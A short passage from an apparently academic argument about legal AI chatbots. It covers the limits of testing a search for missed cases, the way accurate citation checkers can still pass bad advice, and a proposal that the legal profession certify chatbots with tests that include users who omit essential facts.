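The reply is weaker for premise 4. Researchers can measure how often a search misses cases they already know about, as Boven and colleagues did, but not how often it misses cases nobody has identified. Several accurate checkers can also all approve the same bad advice, because case A would pass every test of the citation itself.

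The user can't run these tests herself, so she has to rely on whoever does. Escher and colleagues suggest that the legal profession could set standards for evaluating and certifying chatbots. A certificate based only on whether citations are real and accurate would miss the failure that most worried the attorneys in their study, so the tests would also have to include users who leave out an essential fact.
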